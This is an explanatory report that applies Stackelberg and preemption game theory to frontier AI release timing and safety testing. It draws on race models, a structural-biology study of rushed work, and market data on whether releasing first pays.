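# Stackelberg leadership and frontier AI releases: does moving first speed up or slow safety investment?

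## What is Stackelberg leadership, and why apply it to AI releases?

The Stackelberg leadership model describes competition in which one firm, the leader, chooses first, and a second firm, the follower, sees that choice before making its own. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg set it out in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* ("Market Structure and Equilibrium"). In his model, the leader earns more than it would if both firms chose at the same time, and the follower earns less. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) mentions airport security and the US air marshals among the model's later uses outside markets for goods.

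Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release new AI models every few months, and each can see what the others release. This raises the question of whether the lab that moves first gains an advantage, and whether it tests its models more or less as a result.

### The calculation

Two firms sell the same product. The price equals 1 minus their total output, so if they make 0.6 units between them, each unit sells for 0.4. Neither firm has costs, so each firm's profit is the price times its own output.

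In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed the case in which both firms choose at the same time. Firm 1 makes q₁, firm 2 makes q₂, and firm 1 earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). For any given q₂, firm 1's profit is largest when q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2, which is called its best response. Firm 2's best response has the same form, and both firms are choosing their best responses only when each makes 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9. Economists call this pair of choices an equilibrium because neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone.

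If firm 1 goes first instead, we can solve the game by working back from the last decision. Firm 2 sees q₁ and makes (1 − q₁)/2. Firm 1 can predict this, so it substitutes that formula into its own profit, which becomes q₁(1 − q₁)/2 and is highest at q₁ = 1/2. Firm 2, the follower, then makes 1/4, and the price falls to 1/4.

| | Both choose at once | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1/3 each | 1/2 | 1/4 |
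| Price | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Profit | 1/9 each | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The leader earns 12.5 percent more than it would if both firms moved simultaneously, while the follower earns about 44 percent less. Their combined profit is also lower. Buyers benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

### What the leader's advantage depends on

The leader gains from moving first only if it commits to its output, meaning that it makes a choice it cannot easily reverse and that rivals can observe before they act. A finished factory can serve as a commitment, but an announcement of planned output usually cannot. Without a commitment, the leader would cut back once the follower had settled on 1/4, because making 3/8 instead of 1/2 would earn it 9/64 (about 0.141) instead of 0.125. A follower who expected this would make more than 1/4 to begin with, and the two firms would end up at 1/3 each.

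The follower also has to see the leader's choice. If it can't, it must guess, and the leader can't do anything to reduce the follower's output. The game then becomes Cournot's again. A leader that hides its move therefore loses its advantage, which may surprise readers who think of secrecy as a business asset.

Finally, the follower's best response has to be to do less when the leader does more. In the example, it cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit the leader makes. Outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces more, its rival wants to produce less. Choices are strategic complements if an increase by one firm makes its rival want to increase too, and prices are the usual example. When one of two firms with similar products raises its price, some customers switch to the other, which can then profitably raise its own price. When firms compete on price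 like this, the follower can undercut the leader and may well earn more.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites von Stengel and Zamir for a general theorem: a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy (a lottery over its options) earns at least as much as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The theorem compares leading with choosing at the same time. It does not establish whether leading beats following, which a lab needs to know if it can either release now or let a rival go first.

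The textbook game is also played only once. A follower might threaten to flood the market unless the leader limits its output to 1/3, but in a single round the threat isn't credible, because carrying it out would hurt the follower as well. It can be credible between firms that meet repeatedly, as AI labs do, because punishing the leader now may lead to better treatment later.

### How a frontier model reaches the public

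A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A lab first trains the model by using large computing clusters to adjust its numerical parameters, or weights, based on huge amounts of text and other data. The lab then trains it further to make it useful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Next, the lab's staff start using the model, while testers inside and sometimes outside the company look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to break its safeguards. If the results are bad, the lab may train the model again.

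The developer may then release the model to chosen customers or partners, and later to everyone through an app, paid access for software developers, or published weights. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) sets out three policies for models with strong hacking skills: public release, limited pre-release and withholding the model. The weights of a released version do not change. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that developers stop serving a version after a median of sixteen months.

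Rivals see little of a model's development until the later stages. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this as a lag between when a firm has a capability internally and when that capability becomes observable and starts to earn money. If a move influences rivals only once they can see it, the release matters more to a Stackelberg leader than the training run does.

Safety investment is the time, staff and computing power that a lab spends on testing a model, on safeguards and on safety research. Delay alone does not count, such as when a lab holds a finished model for six weeks while it waits for more chips. A lab can also invest more in safety without delaying a release, for example by doubling its testing team. Pre-release testing, the checks a lab runs before release, is the part of safety investment that conflicts most directly with releasing quickly. It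 may miss dangers that only public use would reveal.

### Who leads in December 2026

Which AI model leads depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, with 65 points (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese outlet IT之家, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for 16–22 November on Arena, a website where users vote without knowing which model they are judging. Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, but only 24 points behind Gemini's 1,527.

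The lead also changes hands. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the Intelligence Index early in 2026, and in September Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied. A lab can even lead on tests with a model that is not on the market. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its most heavily weighted test and noted that the model was not available at the time.

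Revenue gives a steadier ranking. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, though first place changed hands eleven times. Yet its median frontier release came one week after a rival's, based on only eight releases. A Stackelberg leader is the lab that moves first, which need not be the lab that sells most or scores highest.

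### Where the match is doubtful

The simplest way to apply the Stackelberg model to AI releases is to treat the lab that releases first as the leader, its release as its commitment, and a lab that sees that release before choosing its own as the follower. Several parts of this comparison fit badly.

Stackelberg's model is about output, so it does not apply directly to release dates. The leader in the model gains by producing more, which lowers the price and makes extra units less profitable for the follower. A release date has no such direct effect on price, and a follower cannot respond to an early release by "releasing less". It can release sooner, release later, or release something better or cheaper. It is also unclear whether a date can work as a commitment at all, since a lab may be able to postpone it.

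Capability is more like output. In the demand system that Zhang and colleagues estimate from OpenRouter data, a rival's improvement reduces what a lab would gain from improving its own model, as long as that model has less than 68 percent of the market. The largest share they observe is 47 percent, so capabilities are strategic substitutes on that marketplace when prices are held constant. This is decent evidence that a follower would respond to a leader's more capable model by improving its own model less. The evidence does not apply to release dates, and applies even less to testing.

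Stackelberg assigns the role of leader to one firm in advance, perhaps because it was in the market first. No one assigns that role among AI labs, so they can compete for it. A lab that wants it badly enough may turn to preemption, which means releasing earlier than it would like in order to be ahead, and so lose time it might have spent on testing. There are also more than two candidates. Zhang and colleagues count three developers that each kept over five percent of paid revenue through the last year of their main sample.

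The most serious gap in Stackelberg's original model is that it leaves out testing. Each firm chooses only how much to produce, and the product cannot be dangerous. A model that covers safety needs a second choice, how much to test, and a harm that may fall on the rival as well as on the lab that caused it. It also needs to allow for a follower that learns from watching the leader's AI system in use and may therefore prefer to wait.

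### Why no single model answers the question

Researchers have already modeled Stackelberg games between AI developers and players other than rival developers. Zhang and colleagues pair an AI firm with a regulator. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a lab leads by setting its release policy, and the followers are software defenders and attackers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is closer to this report's question because the leader chooses its level of safety investment, but the followers are firms that build products on the leader's model. As customers rather than rivals, they bear the cost of accidents and benefit when the leader is careful.

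Most formal models of AI races have rivals move simultaneously. One example is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND. It models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could stand in for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

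One of the two countries will get AGI first and receive A, and the other will receive B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk.

If its rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − x. That is worth (1/2 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. When the gain exceeds c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When c exceeds the gain, there are two equilibria: both stay at baseline, or both accelerate. Both countries prefer the first, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to.

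"First mover" in this model means the country that gets AGI first, not one that chooses before the others. Abraham and colleagues list sequential moves and a second-mover advantage as possible extensions. The following calculation, made for this report, applies their formulas to invented numbers to illustrate the effect of changing the order of play. Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, so that accelerating alone brings a gain of 2 before the cost.

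- With c = 3, a leader that visibly chooses baseline leaves its follower with 6 for doing the same and 5 for accelerating. The follower stays at baseline, and both get 6. Going first removes the risk that they end up accelerating together for 3 each.
- With c = 1, the follower gets 7 from accelerating against a cautious leader and 6 from matching it. It accelerates, and the leader, foreseeing this, accelerates too. Both get 5, exactly as in the simultaneous game.

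So a visible first move can preserve caution when the shared danger is large compared with the prize, but has no effect when it is small. A country whose rival has accelerated incurs c whether or not it accelerates too, which makes accelerating more attractive. Acceleration is therefore a strategic complement, whereas output in Stackelberg's 1934 model is a strategic substitute. Much of this depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger, which the RAND researchers say could be changed.

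Other recent models also use simultaneous moves. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round of a race, and the unsafe option moves them forward one and a half times as fast. Fudenberg and Koh's model is further from the one-shot game. Its two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other's progress, but safety advances at a fixed rate that neither firm can affect. The rate of safety learning is also fixed and outside the players' control in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two players racing to move first. Models of this sort can explain when labs hurry or hold back, but not how much a lab spends on testing.

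An answer therefore has to draw on the economics of commitment, research on patent races, studies of when it pays to wait and learn, and newer models of AI races.

Whether the leader gains profit or market share from moving first is a separate question from whether safety investment rises. A lab might gain by releasing early and cutting its tests short, or it might gain a comfortable lead and use some of that time for more testing. The leader might also spend more on safety while its rival spends less. Even if total safety investment rises, too little might go toward the most serious risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should produce considerable safety investment against many types of accident, but that frontier AI companies neglect the research needed to understand and prevent catastrophic ones.

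## Does the leader's advantage survive when the commitment is a release date?

Whether moving first is an advantage depends on how the follower reacts. In *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985), Esther Gal-Or proved that, of two identical firms, the leader earns more if their choices are strategic substitutes and the follower earns more if they are strategic complements.

Price competition is an example of the second case. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. In a calculation made for this report, each firm charges 0.667 and earns 0.444 if they set prices at the same time. If one firm sets its price first, it charges 0.714 and the follower charges 0.679. The leader then earns 0.446 and the follower earns 0.460, so both gain, but the follower gains more.

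Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that in symmetric games like these, under fairly mild conditions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both chose at once. The follower in Stackelberg's output game earns less, with a profit of 1/16 instead of the 1/9 it would earn if both chose at once.

Which kind of game the labs are playing is harder to tell with release dates. If one lab commits to a later date, a rival might also choose a later date, or it might take the opportunity to release first.

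### The race to lead

Economists first studied this sort of timing in firms adopting new technology. In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), two identical firms decide when to adopt an innovation that lowers their costs. The first to adopt profits at its rival's expense, but adoption may get cheaper the longer a firm waits. Each firm fixes its date in advance and keeps to it whatever the other does. In equilibrium, the two firms adopt at different dates. Smirnov and Wait, in *Blocking entry in a timing game*, point out that the earlier firm can earn more when dates are fixed in advance. The leader can therefore have an advantage when firms commit to dates, at least when neither can react to the other.

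In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) let the firms react to each other's planned adoption dates. Suppose firm A plans to adopt in June and expects to earn more than whichever firm comes second. Firm B would then rather adopt in May, which gives A a reason to adopt in April. This continues until adoption is so early, and so expensive, that the firm that goes first earns no more than the one that follows.

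Fudenberg and Tirole also found that this equality between leader and follower does not generally hold in games with more than two firms. When the gain from preemption is small enough, there is a second equilibrium in which both firms adopt late and at the same time, which is the best outcome they can share.

### A model of AI release dates

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this reasoning to AI labs. Two labs start developing a model at time 0, and each chooses when to release. A model released at time t has quality

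q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt),

so it improves fast at first and then more and more slowly towards a limit of 1. The number γ is the speed of development. The lab that releases first gets a share α of the market and the other gets 1 − α. If they release together, they get half each. A lab's profit is

e^(−rt) × q(t) × its market share,

where r is the discount rate, which makes later profits worth less. The model also harms society by (1 − q)², so a low-quality release does much more damage than a good one. None of this harm enters the lab's profit.

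Qi sets α = 0.7, γ = 1 and r = 0.1. Time has no particular unit. At these values, a model reaches 63 percent of its possible quality at time 1, and a delay of one unit costs a lab about 10 percent of its profit.

A lab with no rival would wait as long as quality's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate. It would release at time ln 11, or about 2.40, when quality is 0.91. The whole market is then worth about 0.715. A planner who also counts the harm would have both labs release slightly later, at 2.64.

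The lab that releases second has nobody left to beat, so it waits until 2.40 and earns 30 percent of 0.715, or about 0.215. The lab that leads at time t earns 0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)), which is less than 0.215 at first and reaches it at t = 0.38. Before that date each lab would rather follow, and after it each would rather lead. Because neither will let the other lead after that date, the first release comes at 0.38. The model's quality is then 0.32. The harm is 0.46, compared with 0.008 for a release at 2.40.

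Qi states that both labs release at 0.38, but the condition that produces this number gives the follower 0.215, which a follower earns only by waiting until 2.40. If both labs released at 0.38, they would split the market and earn about 0.153 each, so either would do better to wait. In the consistent solution, which is the one in Fudenberg and Tirole, one lab releases at 0.38, the other releases at 2.40, and both earn 0.215. Qi does have the follower wait in an extension where one lab develops faster than the other.

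This changes two of the paper's conclusions. Qi predicts that releases will cluster, and cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within two weeks. But in the consistent solution the two releases are about two units of time apart, so the observed clustering counts against the model. The damage from racing is also smaller. On Qi's welfare measure, the race scores −0.59 if both labs rush. It scores about 0.06 if only the leader rushes, according to a calculation made for this report.

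Preemption still accounts for nearly all of the loss. Welfare is 0.702 if both labs release at 2.40 and 0.705 at the social optimum, so a lab that faced no competition would do little damage by ignoring safety. That result depends on the weight given to harm, and making it ten times as large moves the socially optimal release date from 2.64 to about 3.29.

The size of the first-mover advantage matters a great deal too. The following figures come from solving Qi's condition for other values of α.

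| First-release share (α) | Leader's release date | Harm from that release | Profit of each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.67 | 0.04 | 0.350 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.286 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.215 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.072 |

The labs earn less when being first is worth more, because they compete harder for it. Even if being first brings a share of only 51 percent, the leader releases well before 2.40.

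### What if one lab commits to a date?

In Qi's model, the labs race because neither can promise to wait. Qi also considers promises, but both labs make them at the same time. In a Stackelberg version, one lab commits to a release date first, and its rival sees that date before choosing its own. The following calculation, made for this report, applies Qi's formulas and baseline numbers to that case. The leader is the lab that chooses its date first, even if it releases second.

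If the leader names a date before 0.38, the rival lets it go first and releases at 2.40. The leader then earns 70 percent of a small amount, never more than 0.215, because its model is poor. If the leader names a date between 0.38 and 2.40, the rival does better by releasing just before that date, which leaves the leader with 30 percent of the market. If the leader names a date after 2.40, the rival releases at 2.40 and the leader has only lost time.

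| Date the leader names | Rival's response | Leader earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | waits until 2.40 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | releases just before | 0.112 | 0.262 |
| 1.00 | releases just before | 0.172 | 0.400 |
| 2.40 | releases just before | 0.215 | 0.501 |

The leader can earn at most about 0.215 whatever date it names, and it would earn that much in the race anyway, so it no longer has the advantage it had in Stackelberg's output game. The follower can more than double its profit. Over most of this range, a later date from one lab leads to a later date from the other, so the dates behave like strategic complements and the follower gains, as Gal-Or's result would suggest.

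The last row matters most for safety. A lab that promises to wait until 2.40, and is believed, loses nothing by it, and its rival and the public benefit. Both models come out at a quality of about 0.91, whereas in the race one of them would have come out at 0.32.

A short delay is much worse for the leader than a long one. A lab that commits to a release date of 0.50 instead of 0.38 gives up first place and gains almost no quality, so it loses about half its profit. It has to wait until 2.40 to recover that loss.

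But the leader gains nothing by waiting, because its payoff is the same at 0.38 and 2.40. A small consideration could therefore decide between them. A lab that cares even a little about harm to the public or its own reputation would choose 2.40, while one that minds seeing a rival ahead would choose 0.38. Each lab would also prefer the other to make the promise, because the lab that doesn't promise earns 0.501. If both promised to wait until 2.40, each would earn 0.358, so Qi's version with two promises looks more attractive to a lab than promising alone.

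The promise must also be binding. As 2.40 approaches, a lab that could break its word would want to release just before its rival and take the 0.501. If the rival suspected this, it would release earlier, and the race would start again.

### The assumptions behind the free promise

The result depends above all on Qi's simplifying assumption that the first lab to release gets 70 percent of the market whether it is ahead by a day or by two years. The rival releases late because it can release just before the leader's date and still get the full first-mover advantage.

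The advantage could instead grow with the lead, so that a lab ahead by one unit of time or more gets 70 percent, a lab half a unit ahead gets 60 percent, and so on in proportion. In a calculation made for this report, with Qi's other numbers unchanged, two labs that fix their dates at the same time each choose 1.10 and earn 0.299. If one lab commits first, its best date is about 1.19, and the rival responds with 1.12. The leader then earns about 0.300 and the follower about 0.310. As in the earlier example with prices, both labs gain and the follower gains more. Both also release slightly later.

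In this version, a promise to wait until 2.40 now reduces the leader's earnings. The rival releases at 1.40, early enough to get the full 70 percent, and the leader again earns 0.215, which is 28 percent less than it would earn without the promise. The public benefits because both models still come out later than 1.10.

A gradual advantage also allows the late equilibrium that Fudenberg and Tirole describe. Suppose both labs have a model ready and can release it as soon as the other does. If one releases at 2.0, its rival follows the same day, and the first lab gets half the market with a slightly worse model than if it had waited. Neither gains by releasing early, so both can wait until 2.40 and earn 0.358 each, without any promise to do so. Releases then cluster, as Qi predicts, but late. This equilibrium doesn't exist in Qi's model, where a lab that releases even a minute after its rival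 gets only 30 percent of the market.

Qi's main model also assumes that the labs develop at the same speed. In an extension with a faster and a slower lab, Qi concludes that the faster one races harder. The condition behind this conclusion compares what the faster lab earns by leading with what the slower lab earns by following, but no lab chooses between those two outcomes. The faster lab's actual constraint is the date at which the slower lab would want to lead.

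If the rival develops at half the speed, it would rather follow until about 0.62. The faster lab can wait until just before then and earn 0.303, while the slower one earns 0.175. Under Qi's condition, the faster lab would release at 0.30, but in the corrected calculation, also made for this report, a lab with a real technical lead earns more than its rival and can take longer to release. This advantage comes from being better at development, not from having committed first.

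The pressure to release early grows with the number of labs. In Qi's baseline case, the release date falls from 0.38 with two labs to 0.17 with three. But Qi divides the market left over by the leader equally among the followers and does not let them compete for second place, so Fudenberg and Tirole's warning about games with more than two firms applies.

### When safety has to be bought

In Qi's model, a lab can make its product safer only by waiting, and a month without testing makes the product as safe as a month of careful work. A later release date in this model is therefore weak evidence about safety investment. To find out how competition affects testing, we need a model in which labs pay for testing.

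*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models firms in general, not AI labs. Two players each decide whether to take a risky, irreversible step, such as starting mass production of a self-driving car. The step is profitable if the technology works and brings a loss if it doesn't. Before deciding, each player can pay for tests, which may at any moment prove that the technology works or that it fails. A player grows more confident while the tests turn up nothing, because proof of failure would tend to arrive sooner than proof that the technology works. The first player to take the step earns more than the second, and neither can see what the other has learned or done.

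For AI labs, the risky step would be to release a model and the safe alternative would be to shelve it. Unlike in Qi's model, a lab that releases a bad product suffers the loss itself.

A player without a rival tests until it is confident enough. Bai gives an example in which the first to release earns 1 if the product is good and loses 1 if it is bad. A player that comes second loses 0.7, and in a tie each player loses 0.5. In the full model, with these payoffs and the example's testing costs, a player without a rival keeps testing until it is about 97 percent sure that the product is good.

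Competition can eliminate testing even when tests are free. Suppose both labs are 90 percent sure that their product is good, and one expects the other to release at once without testing. It would earn 0.30 on average by doing the same, but only 0.27 by testing until it is certain and releasing second, so it skips the tests. Each lab would earn about 0.585 if both tested until they were certain, which makes this a race to the bottom in the strict sense. It puts two bad products on the market 10 percent of the time. Cheaper tests alone would not solve the problem, because a lab would still risk losing first place while its tests run.

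These averages were calculated for this report from Bai's payoffs, and they suggest that the problem is narrower than Bai states. According to the paper's main theorem, labs that are at least 75 percent sure their model is safe can end up releasing it untested when testing is cheap enough. But at 80 percent, a lab whose rival releases at once earns 0.10 by doing the same and 0.24 by testing for free and releasing second. Skipping free tests earns a lab more only when it is at least about 88 percent sure. The conclusion that competition reduces testing still holds, but mostly for labs that already think their model is safe. Those labs may be wrong, and they would need tests to find out.

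Bai finds that at lower levels of confidence, labs do test, then stop at a random moment. A lab that always stopped at the same point would invite its rival to release just before it, as happened to the leader that named a date in Qi's model. A lab that wants to be first therefore has a reason to keep its date secret, but one that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to announce it.

Bai also finds that while both labs are still fairly uncertain, tests are strategic complements. Each lab's testing encourages the other's, because a lab has less to lose by testing longer if its rival is testing too. When both are pessimistic, tests can become substitutes, with one lab giving up at once and the other testing because it no longer has a competitor. How a follower responds to a careful leader may therefore depend on how dangerous both labs believe the technology to be.

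Secrecy makes preemption worse in this model. Bai contrasts it with a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues (2021), in which a player can see whether its rival has invested but may not see that it has quietly given up. A rival that has not invested may have found something wrong, so a player who is about to go first tests more before acting. Frontier labs are in between, because everyone sees a public release but few outsiders learn when a lab shelves an AI model.

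### Evidence from a race among scientists

Theory can show that rivals may rush, but not how much quality they give up. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures this loss in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists want to be the first to publish a structure. They must also deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that checks how well each structure fits the experimental data. These checks measure quality in a way that authors can't manipulate and that doesn't depend on how interesting the protein is.

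Hill and Stein started from a model much like Qi's, in which quality grows with time and the first team to publish gets more of the credit. Unlike Qi's labs, the teams can't see how far their rivals have got. The model predicts that important proteins attract more teams, which then hurry and do worse work. To test this, Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

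The more promising proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them two and a half months faster, a reduction of about 11 percent, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Quality also dropped among structures by the same lead scientist, so the drop does not simply reflect careless researchers choosing these proteins. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

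Important proteins might also be harder to work on, which would lower quality without any rushing. Controlling for protein size reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10 percent. Hill and Stein then examined structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals and care less about being first. They spent slightly more time on promising proteins, while university and company teams spent less.

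The difference between the two kinds of team gives a better estimate of the effect of competition. By that estimate, competition cut the time teams took to finish the most promising structures by more than four months, or about 20 percent, and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison works only if important proteins are harder than others by the same amount for both kinds of team. The economists think the true effect may be larger, since the public teams probably compete a little too.

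In an experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others read that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The groups differed much less in how thoroughly they planned to check their work. The group with a rival scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing computer code. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for repeating the main experiment and for running additional ones.

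So these scientists would cut a third of their time but few of their checks. If AI labs behaved similarly, a shorter gap between training and release would overstate how much testing they had given up. But scientists may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip checks, and the archive data show a substantial loss of quality. A larger version of the survey, with 8,237 researchers in ten fields, found that competition shortened projects in every field and reduced checking in nearly all.

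The reward for being first in this field is fairly modest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that races are not winner-take-all, and that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. A lab could have reason to hurry without expecting to win the whole market, which fits the first row of the table for Qi's model.

Other scientists later deposited better versions of many rushed structures, which closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. But improving a structure usually means starting again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions. An AI lab can also replace a rushed model with a better one, but that can't undo harm people have already suffered.

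## How much is releasing first worth in the AI market?

In Qi's model, labs rush because the first to release gets 70 percent of the market, but that figure is an assumption. The real advantage could be smaller and could fade within months. Studies of how customers choose between AI models now give some idea of its size.

### Where an advantage could come from

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) collects the reasons economists and competition authorities have given for expecting a first-mover advantage in AI. The best known is user data. People who use a model show what they want from it and correct its mistakes. The lab trains on this data, and the better model attracts more users. Unusual requests are especially valuable because a lab can't easily anticipate them before release.

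Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, doubt that this loop is always strong. As Choi and colleagues summarise the argument, the loop is weaker if rivals can get similar data, or if a model soon stops improving with more of it. Hagiu (2024) argues in the lecture slides *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* that strong data loops are rare. Google's search engine is one of the few examples, because people's use of it clearly reveals what they prefer and the system learns from this automatically. Many other firms have to ask users for feedback or pay staff to interpret users' behaviour. Hagiu thought that chatbot makers had made significant progress by early 2024, for instance by asking users to choose between answers. But a rival can buy data, which is easier than winning users, or start from public data and open models.

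*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) also found that the data loops behind the dominance of search engines and social media were largely absent from generative AI. Three of the four authors have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on competition cases, and Farronato later joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

What a model learns about a single customer may matter more. If a chatbot gets better at a company's work the longer its staff use it, the company has to start again if it moves to a rival. Hagiu expects these switching costs to grow with use, and Choi and colleagues expect the same for AI agents that learn a person's habits. The lab that wins a customer first then has an advantage, unless the customer can take its usage history to a competitor.

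Reputation could also help the lab that releases first. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on OpenRouter and on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service whose customers mostly use OpenAI's models. Two of its four authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon. Open models on OpenRouter cost about 87 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models handled most of the traffic. Customers may distrust lesser-known brands or worry about privacy and support, though the benchmarks may also miss differences in quality. A lab can build a good reputation without releasing first, and a dangerous early release could ruin that reputation.

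Choi and colleagues also argue that the market can support fewer labs as frontier models get more expensive. But higher costs favour the labs with the most money and computing power, which may not be the first to release. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj similarly expect the industry to become concentrated through tight control of complementary assets, which are the specialised infrastructure and skills that a firm needs to enter the market.

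### What customers do when a new model appears

Demirer and colleagues compared the use of leading models on OpenRouter in the 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one as use of the new model rose. Rival models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little. Claude 4 Sonnet later took its usage mainly from Claude 3.7. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 seem to have brought in new usage without taking much from other models. The Grok model won a large share within a week, helped by a popular coding app that offered it free.

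So releasing a better model doesn't seem to take many existing customers from rivals, at least in the first few weeks. Customers may be attached to the lab they already use, in which case a lab benefits from reaching them first. Or they may use different labs' models for different tasks, in which case the order of release matters little. *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech's summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented these results, allows for both explanations. It describes as surprising that older models often keep their users on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy.

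The method also can't separate the effect of a launch from anything else that happened at the same time. And because usage was growing fast, a launch could have attracted new customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, even if the rival's usage didn't fall.

Market shares suggest that customer loyalty is limited. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's usage at some point in 2025. The ten leading models in December accounted for about 60 percent of usage, and none had been released by February. The 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, again reports frequent turnover.

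Zhang and colleagues found that revenue was steadier. Demirer and colleagues count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and these counts can differ from revenue because some of the most popular models were very cheap. Anthropic usually led on revenue despite typically releasing a week after a rival, which suggests that releasing a few days earlier is worth little to a lab selling to developers.

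In Azure's records, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90 percent of their usage to a single model, so they were probably just trying out the others. In the survey by Asoni and colleagues, business leaders also reported working with several providers at once. A firm that has tried a second provider can leave the first more easily, even if it rarely uses the second. But Azure's records can't show how often firms changed labs, because most of the popular models there came from OpenAI.

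OpenRouter grouped each model's users in its 2025 data by the month they started and counted how many came back. Most left quickly, but about 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among later starters. Gemini 2.0 Flash never had such a group, despite its early success. OpenRouter attributes the pattern to customers staying with the first model that can do a job no earlier model could. The company sells access to hundreds of competing models and benefits when customers want a choice, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate their loyalty. But people who try a model in its first month may be keener than those who come later.

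If OpenRouter is right, the reward goes to the first model that does the job well enough. A lab that releases a weaker model a month earlier wouldn't get that reward. This gives labs a reason to finish their work before releasing, although a model can be good enough for a customer's job and still be dangerous.

Everyday chatbot users may be more loyal than developers. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. By October 2025 it had over 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports a total of 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than 1 billion in the year to October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. A weekly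 count leaves out people who use the app only now and then, so OpenAI's lead is probably larger than the two totals suggest.

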